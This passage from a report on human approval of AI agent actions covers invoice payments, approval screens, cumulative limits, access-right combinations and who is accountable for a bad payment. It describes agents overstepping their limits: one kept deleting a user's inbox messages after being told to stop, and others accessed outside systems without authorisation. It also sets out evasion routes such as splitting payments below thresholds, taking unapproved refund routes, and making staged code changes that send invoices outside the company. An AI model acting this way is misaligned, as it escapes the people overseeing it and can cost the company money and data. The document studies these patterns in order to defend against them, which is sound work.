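The study doesn't show that an agent could talk a finance manager into a bad payment. The participants were discussing policies and charity with strangers, not their employer's money, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An ordinary agent isn't told to do that, although an attacker could tell it to. The results still support keeping the agent's explanation off the approval screen. If the company allows a chat, it could limit the agent to 50 words per message, but in the study an AI with that limit was still as persuasive as a trained debater.

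### Evidence that the agent didn't choose

The best remedy is to give the approver information from sources the agent can't select or edit. For an invoice, an ordinary program can fetch the purchase order, the warehouse's delivery record and earlier payments to the supplier. Adding more of the agent's own reasoning is less useful. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the reasoning their agents displayed because reading it took too much time or attention.

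*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. The approval app could therefore show the finance manager the invoice and the delivery record, ask her how much the company owes, and only then show her the agent's request for £5,000. If she had entered £500, the app would stop the payment. Her answer would also give the auditor some evidence that she understood what she was approving. At five minutes each, 20 requests a day would take 100 minutes, so most companies would reserve this method for large or unusual payments.

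Deciding before the agent proposes anything should fully protect an approver from its framing. Yan tested this with a second group, who set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information before the day began. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, a higher share than people who had set no rules. Yan had recruited part of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. But the 16 "never" rules, which did settle the question in advance, blocked 31 unwanted actions without prompting anyone. A company that knows it will never want an agent to do something should forbid it instead of asking an approver each time.

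A second reviewer helps if she collects her own evidence. If both reviewers see only the same two quotes, both will choose the cheaper one. The second reviewer could instead search the purchasing mailbox for other quotes or ring a supplier, looking specifically for reasons to refuse. Collecting separate evidence becomes harder as a company automates more of its work. If one agent pays the invoices and another writes the delivery records, the finance manager may have no independent record to consult.

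*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. It lists automation bias, workload, incomplete information and badly placed approval gates among the reasons review can fail. A company that plants fake harmful requests to test its approvers should therefore include some in which every displayed fact is true but an important document is missing.

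### Harm spread over several approvals

Suppose one approver can sign for payments of up to £5,000, and anything larger needs two. An agent requests twenty payments of £4,900 to the same supplier over a month. The finance manager approves each one, and the company pays out £98,000. The auditor finds twenty valid signatures, but nobody approved the total of £98,000, and no second approver saw any of the requests. This could happen without an attacker if the agent finds that small requests go through faster than large ones.

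Cumulative limits, like those in an agent's mandate, solve most of this problem for payments. The company could require two approvers for any payment that takes a supplier's 30-day total above £5,000. The second £4,900 request would then need two approvers, because it would bring the total to £9,800. A fraudster could stay below that limit by spreading payments across twenty accounts, so the company also needs a limit on the combined total for all new payees. The approval screen should display the total as well, because "£4,900 to Example Ltd" looks routine unless the approver can see that it is the fourteenth payment this month and brings the total to £68,600.

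This works because pounds add up. Changes to code don't have a common unit, as the following series shows:

1. In March, an agent adds an option that saves copies of invoices to a temporary folder, to help with debugging.
2. In April, it gives the backup program permission to read that folder.
3. In May, it lets staff choose where backups go.
4. In June, it changes one setting so that backups go to an outside address.

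Each change has a plausible purpose, and the last is only one line long. Together they send the company's invoices to a stranger. A rule that flags outside addresses might catch the June change, but it wouldn't show the head of engineering what the backups now contain. To see that, she would need to compare the new version with the last one somebody reviewed as a whole, perhaps three months earlier, and few teams have time to do that for every release.

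A company can list pairs of access rights that no single account should have, such as creating suppliers and approving payments to them, and check an account's complete set of rights before each change to them. This catches a dangerous pair even if the account got the first right a year ago. But a system with 40 rights has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so the company will list only the combinations that someone has thought of. Information is harder to control than access rights, because an agent can combine what it learned from two harmless files, and removing its access doesn't delete copies it has already made.

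*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that approving each action is "impossible by construction" when an agent plans, acts and remembers over a long task, so people have to review a record of its actions instead. A company can still require signed approval for the few actions that matter most, but the argument means that someone should also regularly read the record of a whole task, including the steps that nobody had to approve. Few people seem ready for this, since only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

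### Actions that never reach the approval gate

An approval rule affects only the actions that pass through it. Albert Biketi, Yubico's chief product and technology officer, acknowledges this in the company's leaflet, where he calls hardware evidence without enforcement "a signature with no enforcement point". To address this, Yubico works with Delinea, a company that controls access to other systems. Yubico describes a joint design in which a workflow stops at a sensitive step until a person signs with a YubiKey.

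An approval gate covers only the steps someone has connected to it. An invoice agent's payments may all need a signature at the bank, but money can also leave through a company card, a refund in the online shop or a direct debit. The agent can also commit the company to a purchase by email, without making a payment. If the approved route takes an hour and a refund takes a second, an agent told to finish quickly may choose the refund.

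A written instruction to confirm before acting can't prevent an agent from acting without confirmation. Yan describes a safety researcher who gave her agent this instruction. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Even a gate in the right place can miss actions if it relies on inference to classify them. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort each tool by its consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the rule for each type of action was "never", the program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced that to 11%, but raised the share of unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. The error rate may be lower in ordinary use because the test deliberately included ambiguous tools, but it could be higher where tools have deliberately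 misleading descriptions, which the test didn't include.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. A signature requirement can't stop an action that an agent never submits for approval.

A company should start with the harm it wants to prevent and identify the ways an agent could cause it. To protect its money, for example, it can list every account, card and program that can spend it, and find out which ones an agent can reach. It should then put a signature check on each of those or remove the agent's access. The list will never be complete, so the agent should also run on a machine that can connect only to approved services. Companies that buy security keys still have to do this ordinary security work.

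### Is the named approver really responsible?

If the £5,000 payment turns out to be fraudulent, the record will identify the finance manager as the approver. People disagree about whether that makes her responsible in any useful sense, whatever the law says about the company.

Phil Calvin, Delinea's chief product officer, said in an announcement with Yubico that with hardware approval, every high-risk action by an agent "can be traced back to a verified human decision". Both companies sell the products in question, but the argument has merit. If nobody has to sign, each person can assume that somebody else checked. People who know their name will be on a payment may take more care, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. The signature also protects the finance manager. If the agent pays £9,000 to somebody else, she can show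 that she approved only £5,000 to Example Ltd.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a person in the loop is not enough, because the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, while developers provide hardly any of the means to do it well. Agents produce information faster than people can read it, and people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to check it. On this view, a finance manager who hasn't processed an invoice for two years gradually gets worse at judging them, even though her signature is still valid. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control.

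According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, attributing responsibility for a system's behaviour requires tracing that behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. A signature helps identify the person, but it doesn't establish that they understood the behaviour or could influence it.

Even if its approvers catch 60% of harmful requests, the example company can expect them to sign about two a year. If it allows 30 seconds per request, it has accepted roughly that result to save time. If the company disciplines the finance manager when one of the two is discovered, it punishes her for a failure it planned for. The punishment may also teach her to refuse anything unusual, or to stop reporting her mistakes.

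The finance manager is fairly to blame if she approved forty payments in a minute, lent someone her key and PIN, or ignored a warning in bold type that the account was new. In less clear cases, it matters whether she had the time, evidence and skill to catch the problem, and whether she could refuse without being penalised. The company controls most of these conditions. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to train approvers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and give them enough practice to keep their skills. For example, the finance manager might process ten invoices a month by hand, and hand approvals to someone else after an hour.

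The record should therefore name more people than the approver. Someone set the £5,000 limit, someone decided what the approval screen displays, and someone connected the agent to the bank and left the refund system open. These people had more influence over the outcome than the finance manager had in her 30 seconds. The company can require them to sign their decisions with the same kind of key she uses, so that an auditor investigating a bad payment can identify them as well as her.
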